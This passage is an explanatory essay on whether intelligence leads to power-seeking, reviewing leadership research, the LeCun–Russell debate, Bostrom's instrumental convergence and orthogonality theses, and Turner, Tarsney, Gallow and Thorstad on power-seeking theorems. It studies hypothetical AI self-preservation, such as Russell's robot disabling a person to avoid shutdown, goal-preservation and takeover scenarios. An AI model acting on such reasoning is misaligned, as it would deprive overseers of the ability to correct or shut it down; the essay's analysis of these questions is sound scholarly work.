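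The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count what people can do with their tools as part of human intelligence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that our "(contingent) mastery of our tools", not our biology, sets human intelligence apart, and that advances in AI will often improve "human intelligence (abilities)". This differs slightly from the common summary of Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), *AI as Normal Technology*, that human power comes from tools and not from raw intelligence, because that summary treats intelligence as separate from the use of tools.

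On this usage, a doctor becomes more intelligent when her hospital buys a scanner, and the online copy of a program is more intelligent than the isolated one. The usage is reasonable for describing what humanity can do, but it doesn't work for the fixed-means comparison, which has to separate the doctor from the scanner.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple automated tools at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, objects that evolution on the African savanna never selected for good forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are close to the best possible. They answer that he assumes biology sets the limits of human ability, a view they reject because better polls and training improve human forecasts without changing the brain. They also think that enormous amounts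 of calculation help much less in forecasting than in chess.

Both sides could be right about brains and still disagree about forecasts. To settle the prediction, researchers would have to give people and AI systems the same polls and software and compare their results. If the AI did just as well alone as with the human team, it would be hard to credit the result to people's skill with tools.

Their argument is also compatible with the capacity claim. A chimpanzee with a laptop can't do much more than a chimpanzee without one, so tools add a great deal only to minds that can learn to use them. Somebody also had to invent the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor do challenge the inference that a very intelligent system will be very powerful. They say many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them just by improving its own design. Kapoor said on a Carnegie Endowment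 podcast that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to gain real-world power.

That is true of a system that waits for people to give it access. It is less clear for a system that can persuade people to make those choices or find a way around them. This again raises the question of how much weight to give skill at gaining a position. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of these limits *should* be external, so their view is partly a recommendation about what to build.

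### Do intelligent people end up in charge?

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 independent samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. It rose to 0.27 after they corrected for range restriction, because people in such samples often differ less in intelligence than the whole population does. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in leadership.

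The correlation between intelligence and leadership was stronger when researchers measured intelligence by other people's impressions instead of a written test, possibly because people assume leaders are clever. But objective measures of leadership and people's perceptions of it had about the same correlation with intelligence.

If we use 0.27 instead of 0.7 in the earlier calculation, the most powerful person in 3.5 million would be only 1.35 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 9% of the population would be more intelligent. Leadership in these samples is a rough substitute for power, but the result shows that we should expect few geniuses among rulers even if intelligence helps people gain power.

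Other traits may account for part of the 0.27 correlation. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) point out that earlier studies didn't test intelligence, personality and gender together, and that several personality traits had correlations of similar size with effective leadership. *Great man or great myth*, a review of a century of research, found that the link between personal traits and effective leadership also varies with the leader's rank, the type of organisation and how researchers measure traits and effectiveness.

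A correlation also assumes a straight line, and the true relation may bend. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested a theory that Simonton had published in 1985. The theory assumes that people can follow a leader who is up to about one standard deviation more intelligent than they are, and that anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. A leader's influence is then the share of the group who can follow her minus the share who might outdo her:

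influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)],

where z is how many standard deviations she is above the group's average and Φ(z) is the share of the group below her. At z = 0.5 the result is about 7%, at 1.2 it is 19%, and at 2 it has fallen to 11%. The peak is at z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. The researchers estimated that the leaders' subordinates had an average IQ of 106, so the best IQ for a leader should be about 18 points higher, or 124.

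Researchers studied 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About eight colleagues rated each manager anonymously, and human resources departments chose the raters so that managers couldn't pick their friends. The researchers could collect scores on a twelve-minute intelligence test from only 171 of the managers. After they accounted for personality, age, gender, company, country and year, ratings on eight of ten effective leadership styles rose with IQ, peaked at about 120 and then fell. The predicted peak was 124, and the difference was small enough to be chance. Adding a straight-line effect of intelligence to other personal traits explained only about half a percentage point more of the variation in ratings, and allowing for a curve explained about another 3.4 points.

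The theory also predicted that managers with very high or very low IQs would show more of the ineffective styles, but the data didn't support that. More importantly, the ratings measure how managers looked to the people they worked with, and Antonakis and colleagues warn that a very intelligent leader might seem ineffective and still get good results. They also expect the peak to be higher for chief executives, and they cite research in which people in the top 1% of intelligence were heavily overrepresented among Fortune 500 CEOs.

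The figures on American presidents come close to a fixed-means comparison, because every president holds the same office. Estimates of the presidents' intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, about twice the correlation in the meta-analysis. Winning the office seems to depend on other things, and the brightest presidents tended to win by the narrowest margins. We would expect this pattern if intelligence helps people use power more than it helps them get it. The evidence is weak, though, because the data cover only 41 presidents, they faced very different wars and economies, and anyone who estimates a dead president's intelligence probably knows how his presidency turned out.

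All these numbers support the correlation claim, at least for the range of intelligence found among managers and presidents. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't prove a constitutive claim, since every animal with a heart might also have kidneys without either organ being part of what the other is. A weak correlation wouldn't refute the capacity claim, because that claim is about what people could do with the same means, and the people in these samples had very different means.

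The data count against defining intelligence as the power a person actually has. If the two were the same thing, accurate measurements of them should agree almost perfectly, but the correlation is only 0.27. A defender of the definition could reply that IQ tests measure the wrong thing and that the real test of intelligence is who ends up in charge. No correlation could refute that reply, but the defender would then have to accept what Patel's questioner said about Trump, Xi and Putin.

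## Does intelligence supply a drive for power?

Most leaders wanted to lead, and a correlation between intelligence and leadership doesn't show where that desire comes from. If it comes from intelligence itself, a sufficiently intelligent machine will have it too. In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that the desire has another source.

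### Horns, elephants and testosterone

LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win a fight but don't make it want to fight. Intelligence likewise helps an animal reach its goals, but the goals came from natural selection. Our primate ancestors lived in groups and were often violent. Intelligence helped them gain rank, and rank helped them reproduce. Because of this history, which machines don't share, people easily mistake intelligence for the wish to dominate.

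Other intelligent animals vary in how much they compete for dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males, who compete for mates, often fight for dominance. Orangutans mostly live alone, and only the males fight, occasionally, over females. The sexes presumably don't differ enough in intelligence to explain these differences in behavior, and LeCun and Zador suggest that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

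This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't include a wish to dominate others. It is weaker evidence against the drive claim, because power is broader than rank. An elephant that never fights for status still looks for water and avoids lions, and both help keep her options open. LeCun and Zador can also attribute this behavior to a survival instinct that machines never had to evolve. But machines without that instinct might still seek power for other reasons.

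### A robot that fetches coffee

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and several researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied with a small model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the best policy for fetching the coffee is to press the button.

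Suppose the reward is 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch off the robot. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Nothing in the model represents hatred, fear or a love of power.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button led to a 5% chance that someone destroyed the robot before it delivered the coffee, its expected reward would fall to 0.95, and it should leave the person alone. Russell answered that he had only described the best action in the model as he defined it. In that model, a robot can have a reason to disable someone without any instinct to do so, but as Zador's objection shows, this reason depends on the situation.

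LeCun had five replies. The robot stops needing to survive once it has delivered the coffee. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent to leave out a way of adding more later. Even a very intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as people are to viruses. Finally, a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power.

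The first reply includes a concession that the robot has a reason to stay switched on until it delivers the coffee, and none of the others contradicts this. LeCun and Zador rejected the drive claim, while Russell defended the means claim, so they could all be right.

Russell's argument that machines would try to preserve themselves doesn't depend on an instinct, though the word "instinct" made this harder to see. In an interview that LeCun quoted in the discussion, Russell called it "simply and mathematically false" that machines would have no reason for a self-preservation instinct. But in an article for Scientific American, he says that a machine's wish to survive would follow from its having a purpose rather than being innate.

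LeCun also argued that goals pursued only as a means must be weak, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But orangutans are solitary and have little to gain from ruling each other, so their behaviour doesn't show what an agent would do if power were very useful to it.

The remaining disagreement, which a definition of intelligence can't settle, was about whether people can give machines safe objectives. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that didn't share human values. Russell replied that people do it all the time, and mentioned social media systems that maximise clicks. When LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing this years earlier, Russell took it as proof that the company had originally chosen the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while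 Russell would not accept the remaining 0.1% risk to humanity's existence.

### Reasons that come with almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made Russell's argument more than ten years earlier. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and prevent changes to their goals. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It could play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to take some, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid taking other people's computers.

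To explain why an agent would protect its goals, he describes one that loves books. If someone gave it the goal of burning books, it would spend its future working against what it wants now, so it has a reason to resist the change. He allows for exceptions. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals, and let others see this, to deter attackers.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches. With more computing power, Stockfish would search more moves ahead, but its search would never include guarding its power cable. The objection is correct, and it limits Omohundro's argument to systems that can represent and act on the world beyond their task, including their own off switch. He says he is talking about sufficiently powerful systems, but extreme skill at chess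 isn't the kind of power his argument requires.

By "drives" Omohundro means tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His robot wants power only for the sake of chess, so he isn't making the drive claim, despite the name. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that a person might resist by willpower. Most people have a reason to file their tax returns, whatever else they want, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file them.

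Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same things, because those things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals (what it wants for its own sake) in a wide range of situations. His examples are survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Greater intelligence makes an agent more likely to notice that these things would help, but its reason to want them comes from its final goal.

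All of these things have drawbacks that sometimes outweigh their benefits. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, which swims around when young, then attaches itself permanently to a rock and digests part of its own brain. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may likewise have little use for more intelligence of its own. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort either, if the agent lacks the technology to do it efficiently or if rivals have already taken them.

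Bostrom also discusses an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips, a case that bears on LeCun's point about the delivered coffee. The agent could still have a use for power after making them, because it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly and could gather more resources to keep checking. If another check would reduce the chance of a mistake from two in a million to one in a million, that check is worth a millionth of the value of the whole goal. The agent will skip it if avoiding the effort is worth more. So LeCun's reply works if the robot has even a small preference for avoiding further effort, but not if it has none.

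### Almost any goal, at almost any level of intelligence

Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other. A superintelligent AI could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Such skill can serve any end, just as a satnav can direct a driver to a hospital or a casino.

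He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, an intelligent mind could have a final goal other than power. Wanting power for its own sake then can't be part of intelligence, so the drive claim is false.

An intelligent mind would not necessarily seek power, even as a means, because power would get in the way of some goals. For example, if an AI wanted above all to have as little influence over people as possible, better planning would help it give its power away.

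The thesis also allows an AI to want power for its own sake, if someone builds or trains it that way. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against inferring that something is likely because it is possible, a mistake that can make hostile AI seem more probable than the argument shows. But to refute the claim that intelligence supplies a drive for power, it is enough that an intelligent AI without that drive is possible.

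A defender of the drive claim could still object that Bostrom's result follows from his definition of intelligence. If intelligence is only skill at finding means, it doesn't include any particular end. Someone who thinks intelligence also involves judging ends has no reason yet to accept the thesis.

### Could a superintelligence question its goals?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, develop a similar complaint into an objection to the usual case for AI catastrophe. As they reconstruct it, the case has two premises:

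1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

They argue that the first premise is about general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, including reflecting on goals. The second premise is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

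Müller and Cannon argue that instrumental intelligence alone doesn't make a program dangerous. They point out that existing Go programs play better than any human but threaten nobody, because they consider only the game. To become dangerous, a program would have to realise that it could bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. They compare the two kinds of program to a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to follow his orders, and a general, who may decide that a battle isn't worth winning.

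Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. People who worry about AI expect such a system to think of robbing a bank to pay a bribe, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. They don't seem to expect it to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why its insights would be limited to ways of winning.

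In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) answers that the system could consider all of these thoughts and still keep its goal, because it would judge any other goal by its current one. An AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would usually find that switching to protecting ecosystems would not produce more paperclips.

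An AI that values paperclips might change its goal for the sake of paperclips. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refused, and offer to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it agreed.

Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from accepting it. A more intelligent being is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If "killing everyone is bad" means that it would lead to fewer wins at Go, the Go player may correctly reject it. If it means that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, the Go player can agree without caring. Similarly, a good con man understands why his victims value honesty and uses that understanding to cheat them.

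Müller and Cannon anticipate this objection and reply that people do revise their goals after thinking about them. But people usually have several goals, which can conflict, and they are often unsure what they want. A lawyer who stops trying to become a partner because she never sees her children does so because she already cares about them. An AI with one clear goal would have no other goal to give it a reason to change. An AI that learned many conflicting goals from human writing might have such a reason, so how far an AI would revise its goals depends on how people build and train it.

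Häggström admits that his reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and knowing them would make that being act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and Häggström doubts that they all hold. He also concedes that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. In a comment on his paper, Stuart Armstrong suggested a middle possibility, in which minds that reflect on their goals end up with one of a limited number of final goals.

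Bostrom's answer needs fewer assumptions. Even if a fully rational being would have to be moral, another being could fall short of full rationality and still be excellent at planning. It could have a great effect on the world whether or not we call it intelligent. This seems to me the better reply, because the danger depends on what a system can and would do, not on whether it meets a demanding standard of rationality.

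Even if Müller and Cannon are right, their view does not support the claim that intelligence supplies a drive for power, because they hold that a general intelligence could reflect on a desire for power and give it up.

### From useful to catastrophic

Having a reason to seek power is still a long way from taking over the world. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three statements that arguments about AI often run together. Applied to power, they are:

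- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own.

Bostrom asserts the first statement, which is about what would help with a goal, and infers from it the second, which is about what an agent with many goals would do. Thorstad thinks this inference needs a further argument. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he knew he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

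The third statement needs another argument, because it depends on how much power an agent would pursue and what it would sacrifice to get it. Thorstad pursues money and hopes to receive his salary every month, but far fewer people would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks most people don't try partly because they would find ruling the world unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

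Concern for others might not stop an agent from harming them if the gain were large enough. Suppose someone values the money from a bank robbery at 10 points and the harm to others at minus 50. He wouldn't rob the bank, but he would if he valued the money at 60 points. Thorstad recognises this possibility, which he calls "rapid swamping", but thinks that anyone who expects it in AI systems has to argue for it.

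People often try to supply that argument by saying that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would have no obvious reason to overthrow anyone.

Russell gives a more frightening example, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this. It said no, saying its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. The answer is evidence against the idea that an advanced system would misunderstand such a request. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would do if it could act on the request, since a con man would also know the right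 answer.

Thorstad may ask for too much when he says that the case for catastrophe requires a *wide range* of agents to pursue power this far. Carlsmith, in the version of the argument Thorstad quotes, claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Even one such system could cause a catastrophe if all the others were safe. But if the danger comes from only some systems, we can't work out which ones from the fact that power is useful for most goals. Anyone who makes this argument has to explain why those systems would seek so much power when others wouldn't.

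## What the theorems about power-seeking prove

Whether power helps with "most" goals depends on what counts as power and how we count goals. Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples, which left both questions open. Turner and colleagues answered them with definitions precise enough for proving theorems, partly to clarify the dispute between LeCun, Zador and Russell. Other researchers have since extended the theorems, developed alternatives, or argued that the theorems show very little.

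### Power as an average

The agent in Turner and colleagues' theory lives in a world with a finite number of states, such as the rooms and exits of a building. It knows how the world works, always sees which state it is in, and follows the best possible policy. Every state has a reward, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

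Roughly, a state gives the agent power if it could do well from there whatever the rewards turned out to be:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, and V\*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s. E is the average over that distribution. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction at the front converts a total over all future steps into an amount per step.

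In the four-exit example, suppose the agent stays at the exit it chooses and keeps collecting the reward there, while the rooms on the way give no reward. Each exit's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in the hall will choose the highest of three such numbers, which is 3/4 on average. In the right-hand room it can only get D's reward, which is 1/2 on average. So POWER is 3/4 in the hall and 1/2 in the right-hand room.

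The left door is better whenever the highest of the four rewards is at A, B or C, which happens in 3/4 of cases. This number matches the hall's POWER because the chance that D's reward is lower than the hall's best reward equals that best reward. If the hall's best reward is 0.8, for example, D's has an 80% chance of being lower. The overall chance that left is better is therefore the average of the hall's best reward.

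Unlike empowerment, POWER takes account of what happens along the way. Suppose a diner chooses a starter and then a dessert. On the set menu, soup always comes with cake and salad with fruit, while on the other menu she can combine them freely. On either menu, her empowerment is 1 bit after one course and after two, because she can end up with either of two dishes. But only the second menu guarantees that she can have both her favourite starter and her favourite dessert. Turner and colleagues describe an abstract version of this case, in which POWER is higher where the agent can combine its choices freely.

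Their definition of POWER assumes the best possible policy. In a lottery that policy picks the winning ticket, so anyone who buys a ticket counts as able to win, even if she has no way of knowing which ticket to pick. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues suggest using the policy that the agent would really follow. In their example an agent could end up in five places, but two of them require finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With the same random rewards as in the building, the agent's average reward is 1/2 if it acts blindly, 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy places, and 5/6 if it can reach all five.

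In this version, the agent gains power by learning, without acquiring anything. That fits the capacity claim, because an agent that understands more can achieve more from the same position.

### Swapping the rewards

The figure of 3/4 relied on a convenient distribution of rewards, but the main argument works without one. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four exits. The 10 is at D in six of them and at A, B or C in the other 18, so the left door is best in 18 of the 24.

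The general proof pairs each assignment of rewards that favours the right door with one that favours the left. If the right door is best, D must have the highest reward, and swapping the rewards at D and A makes the left door best. Each assignment that favours right is paired with a different one that favours left, so at least as many favour left as right. In fact more favour left, because the assignments with the highest reward at B or C also favour left and aren't in any of these pairs.

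Turner and colleagues prove that the same reasoning works wherever one branch contains a copy of another, meaning that, after some states are relabelled, the agent can do everything in the larger branch that it could do in the smaller one. They say "most reward functions" favour the larger branch when, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning those rewards to states favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

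Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a state the agent can't leave, like the "game over" screen in Pac-Man. If Pac-Man dies now, he can reach only that screen, but if he stays alive, he can still reach thousands of other situations in which he could remain. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should therefore avoid dying, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

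The result is less dramatic than it may sound. The same theorem implies that a robot tends not to stand forever on one particular spot in the middle of a room, because there are many other spots. Shutdown differs only in that the robot can't leave that state. "Seeking power" in this sense also includes ordinary caution, since the robot tends not to break a vase straight away because it can't put the vase back together.

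### What the proof assumes

Much of the difference in POWER comes from irreversible choices. If a two-way door joined the hall and the right-hand room, an agent could correct a bad choice in one step. With γ at 0.99, POWER in the two rooms could then differ by at most 0.01.

An optimal agent doesn't always go where it would have more POWER. Suppose one door leads straight to a room with two exits, and another leads to a lobby with its own exit and a door to the same room. A very patient agent has a POWER of about 3/4 in the lobby and 2/3 in the room. But the direct door is best in about two cases out of three, because it saves a step whenever the best exit is one of the two in the room. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same numbers to show that their theorems aren't true by definition.

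"Most" also means a majority when every assignment of rewards has equal weight. If engineers nearly always put the reward at D, their agents would nearly always go right, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but suspect that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. They also say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, because agents in real tasks can't observe everything and trained agents are rarely optimal.

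They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that avoid shutdown would also take resources from others. They say they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER would disempower anyone else.

### Agents that aren't optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It requires only that the agent is retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as its goal, can change which outcome it brings about. For example, suppose a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Replacing 1 with any other number changes the choice from A to B, so the procedure chooses B for five of the six numbers. A procedure that always chooses A isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

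Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), says that the result covers a range of decision-makers, including optimal agents, random agents, and agents that learn by interacting with their environment. The thesis also applies the reasoning to what agents would learn in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

In the building, an agent that always leaves by the exit with the *lowest* reward also goes left in 3/4 of cases. So does an agent that picks at random among the exits with rewards above 0.5, or among all four if there are none. An agent will go left equally often under any rule that chooses an exit by its reward and otherwise treats the exits alike, however foolish the rule is. The tendency therefore comes from the number of outcomes on each side, and doesn't increase with intelligence. Intelligence matters in a more realistic world because an agent needs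 skill to reach the outcome it is aiming for.

Turner now says that his earlier paper strongly encourages the mistake of assuming that a trained agent aims at the reward its trainers used. In training, reward is a signal that changes the agent's behaviour, much as praise may get a child to practise the piano. The child might end up wanting praise, or might come to love the piano and play when nobody is listening. A theorem about the best way to get reward doesn't establish whether a trained agent will aim at reward or at something else.

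He thinks the 2022 paper makes this mistake to a lesser degree, and he still likes both sets of theorems. But he calls optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI safety, and he hesitated to publicise the 2022 paper because he feared it would reinforce misguided ideas about machines that maximise utility.

### Choosing between lotteries

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory without step-by-step rewards. His agent faces a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, a list of probabilities for those outcomes. The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility.

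Tarsney then considers a "random agent", whose utilities are drawn from a distribution. He assumes only that the distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities, and has zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

He calls a goal weakly convergent if a random agent with two options is at least as likely to choose the one that serves the goal better. The goal is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and "wider" can mean four things:

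| What the more powerful option offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other option offers, and more | Above 1/2 |
| Every lottery the other option offers, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | 1 |
| Every lottery the other option offers once we relabel the outcomes, and more | At least 1/2 |
| The same after relabelling, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Above 1/2, but not always 1 |

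Someone might have the kind of power in the second row if she received money that made every plan she could think of slightly more likely to succeed. Any random agent would take some small risk of a bad outcome to reach that position. Survival usually fits the first row, since a living agent could get the results of being dead by doing nothing. So does free information, because an agent can always ignore it.

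The hall has the kind of power described in the third row. It doesn't lead to D, but if we swap the names of A and D, it leads to everything the right-hand room does and more. Tarsney's theorem guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to go left as right. The actual probability of going left is 3/4 if no two exits are equally good.

He can't guarantee more, because extra options may not help. Suppose one option gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second option has more power by the third definition, because swapping X and Y in the first option gives one of the second's two choices. But an agent will take the first option if it prefers X to Y and the second if it prefers Y to X, and these preferences are equally likely.

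### Two options that power can't rank

The positive results are limited, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that ranking situations by power cannot remove this limit, because any such ranking would leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

With three outcomes, his proof amounts to the following choice. A dinner guest may get fish, curry or stew, and her host offers her either a veto or a request. If she takes the veto, she rules out one dish and the host tosses a coin between the other two. If she takes the request, she names a dish and gets it with probability 3/5, while each of the others has probability 1/5.

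| Guest | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Likes two dishes (utility 1) and hates one (0) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Likes one dish (1) and hates two (0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

A guest who is easy to please wants the power to avoid the one bad dish, while a guest who is hard to please wants the power to get the one good dish. Tarsney's assumptions are consistent with nearly every guest being easy to please, and also with nearly every guest being hard to please. So neither offer gives more power in a sense that would predict a random guest's choice.

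We could break the tie by assuming a distribution for the utilities. If we draw each dish's utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the veto is better in two cases out of three. But this result comes from how we chose to draw the utilities, not from the meaning of "power".

An agent's choice is easier to predict the closer one of its options comes to absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent likes absolute power at least as much as any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the theorems are more informative about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about systems in a world with many agents where none can. Even an agent with a good chance may not try if its prospects are already very good or trying would mean giving up too much.

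One person can have absolute power without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with any other suggestion, so everyone in the group has absolute power over the toppings. People come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way, which is also when it would matter most whether an AI system seeks power.

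### Random desires and even odds

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*, using a similar approach. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. For each way the world might turn out, we draw a random number for how much Sia would like it. The draws are independent, and each is as likely to fall above a common average as below it by the same amount. Gallow shows that in a one-off choice between any two acts with different consequences, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one would make her rich or save her life.

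He does find three biases in other decisions. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average, and averages of random numbers tend to be less extreme than single numbers. Suppose two acts each lead to one certain outcome, while a third tosses a coin between two other outcomes. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, the gamble is the best act about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35%.

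Sia also has a bias towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom predicted. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sia's last bias is towards choices that give her more choices later.

The even odds are consistent with the figure of 3/4 for the left door. Sia is as likely to prefer "leave by D" to "leave by B" as the reverse, but she is more likely to start by going left, because three of the four plans begin that way. In an online discussion of his paper, Gallow agreed that Sia is somewhat biased towards plans that begin by gaining power, because there are more of them. But such plans also tend to leave more to chance, which biases her against them, and Gallow said he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a more complicated case. Chance plays no part in the building, so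 only the number of plans matters there.

One could object that desires aren't independent in this way, since anyone who likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like one with a million and one. Gallow answers that critics should say which distribution they would use instead. That is fair, and people who use the theorems to forecast catastrophe should equally say which distribution they would use.

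Having more choices later also needn't mean having more power in the ordinary sense. An agent that got rid of all the people around it would lose every option that involves dealing with them. If Sia wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

Some people reply that gaining power would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes we know something about the agent's desires. His answer works for downsides that depend on taste, such as a dislike of conflict. It is weaker for lost time and the risk of failure, since these hinder many different goals and a more capable agent could reduce them.

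### Armchairs and old ladies

Thorstad (2024) lists five challenges to theorems of this kind in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. His later paper focuses on three objections to Turner and colleagues.

One objection is that the theorems concern the wrong premise, because they show at most that agents tend to avoid shutdown, not that agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown matters mainly if an agent's goals are already dangerous. Thorstad points out that an agent whose goal is to help people or save the whales can also become better at achieving it.

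This seems right about what the theorems prove, and Turner and colleagues claim little more. Tarsney likewise defends only one premise of the argument for catastrophe. But a tendency to avoid shutdown would still matter if developers relied on the off switch to correct their mistakes.

Thorstad's second objection is that the threat would be easy to remove. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else, so going in is best under most reward functions.

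We can do the same to the building by replacing exit D with nine armchairs and letting the agent sit in any of them forever. If every chair has its own random reward, the right door is now the best choice in 9 cases out of 12, and the POWER of the right-hand room rises from 1/2 to 9/10.

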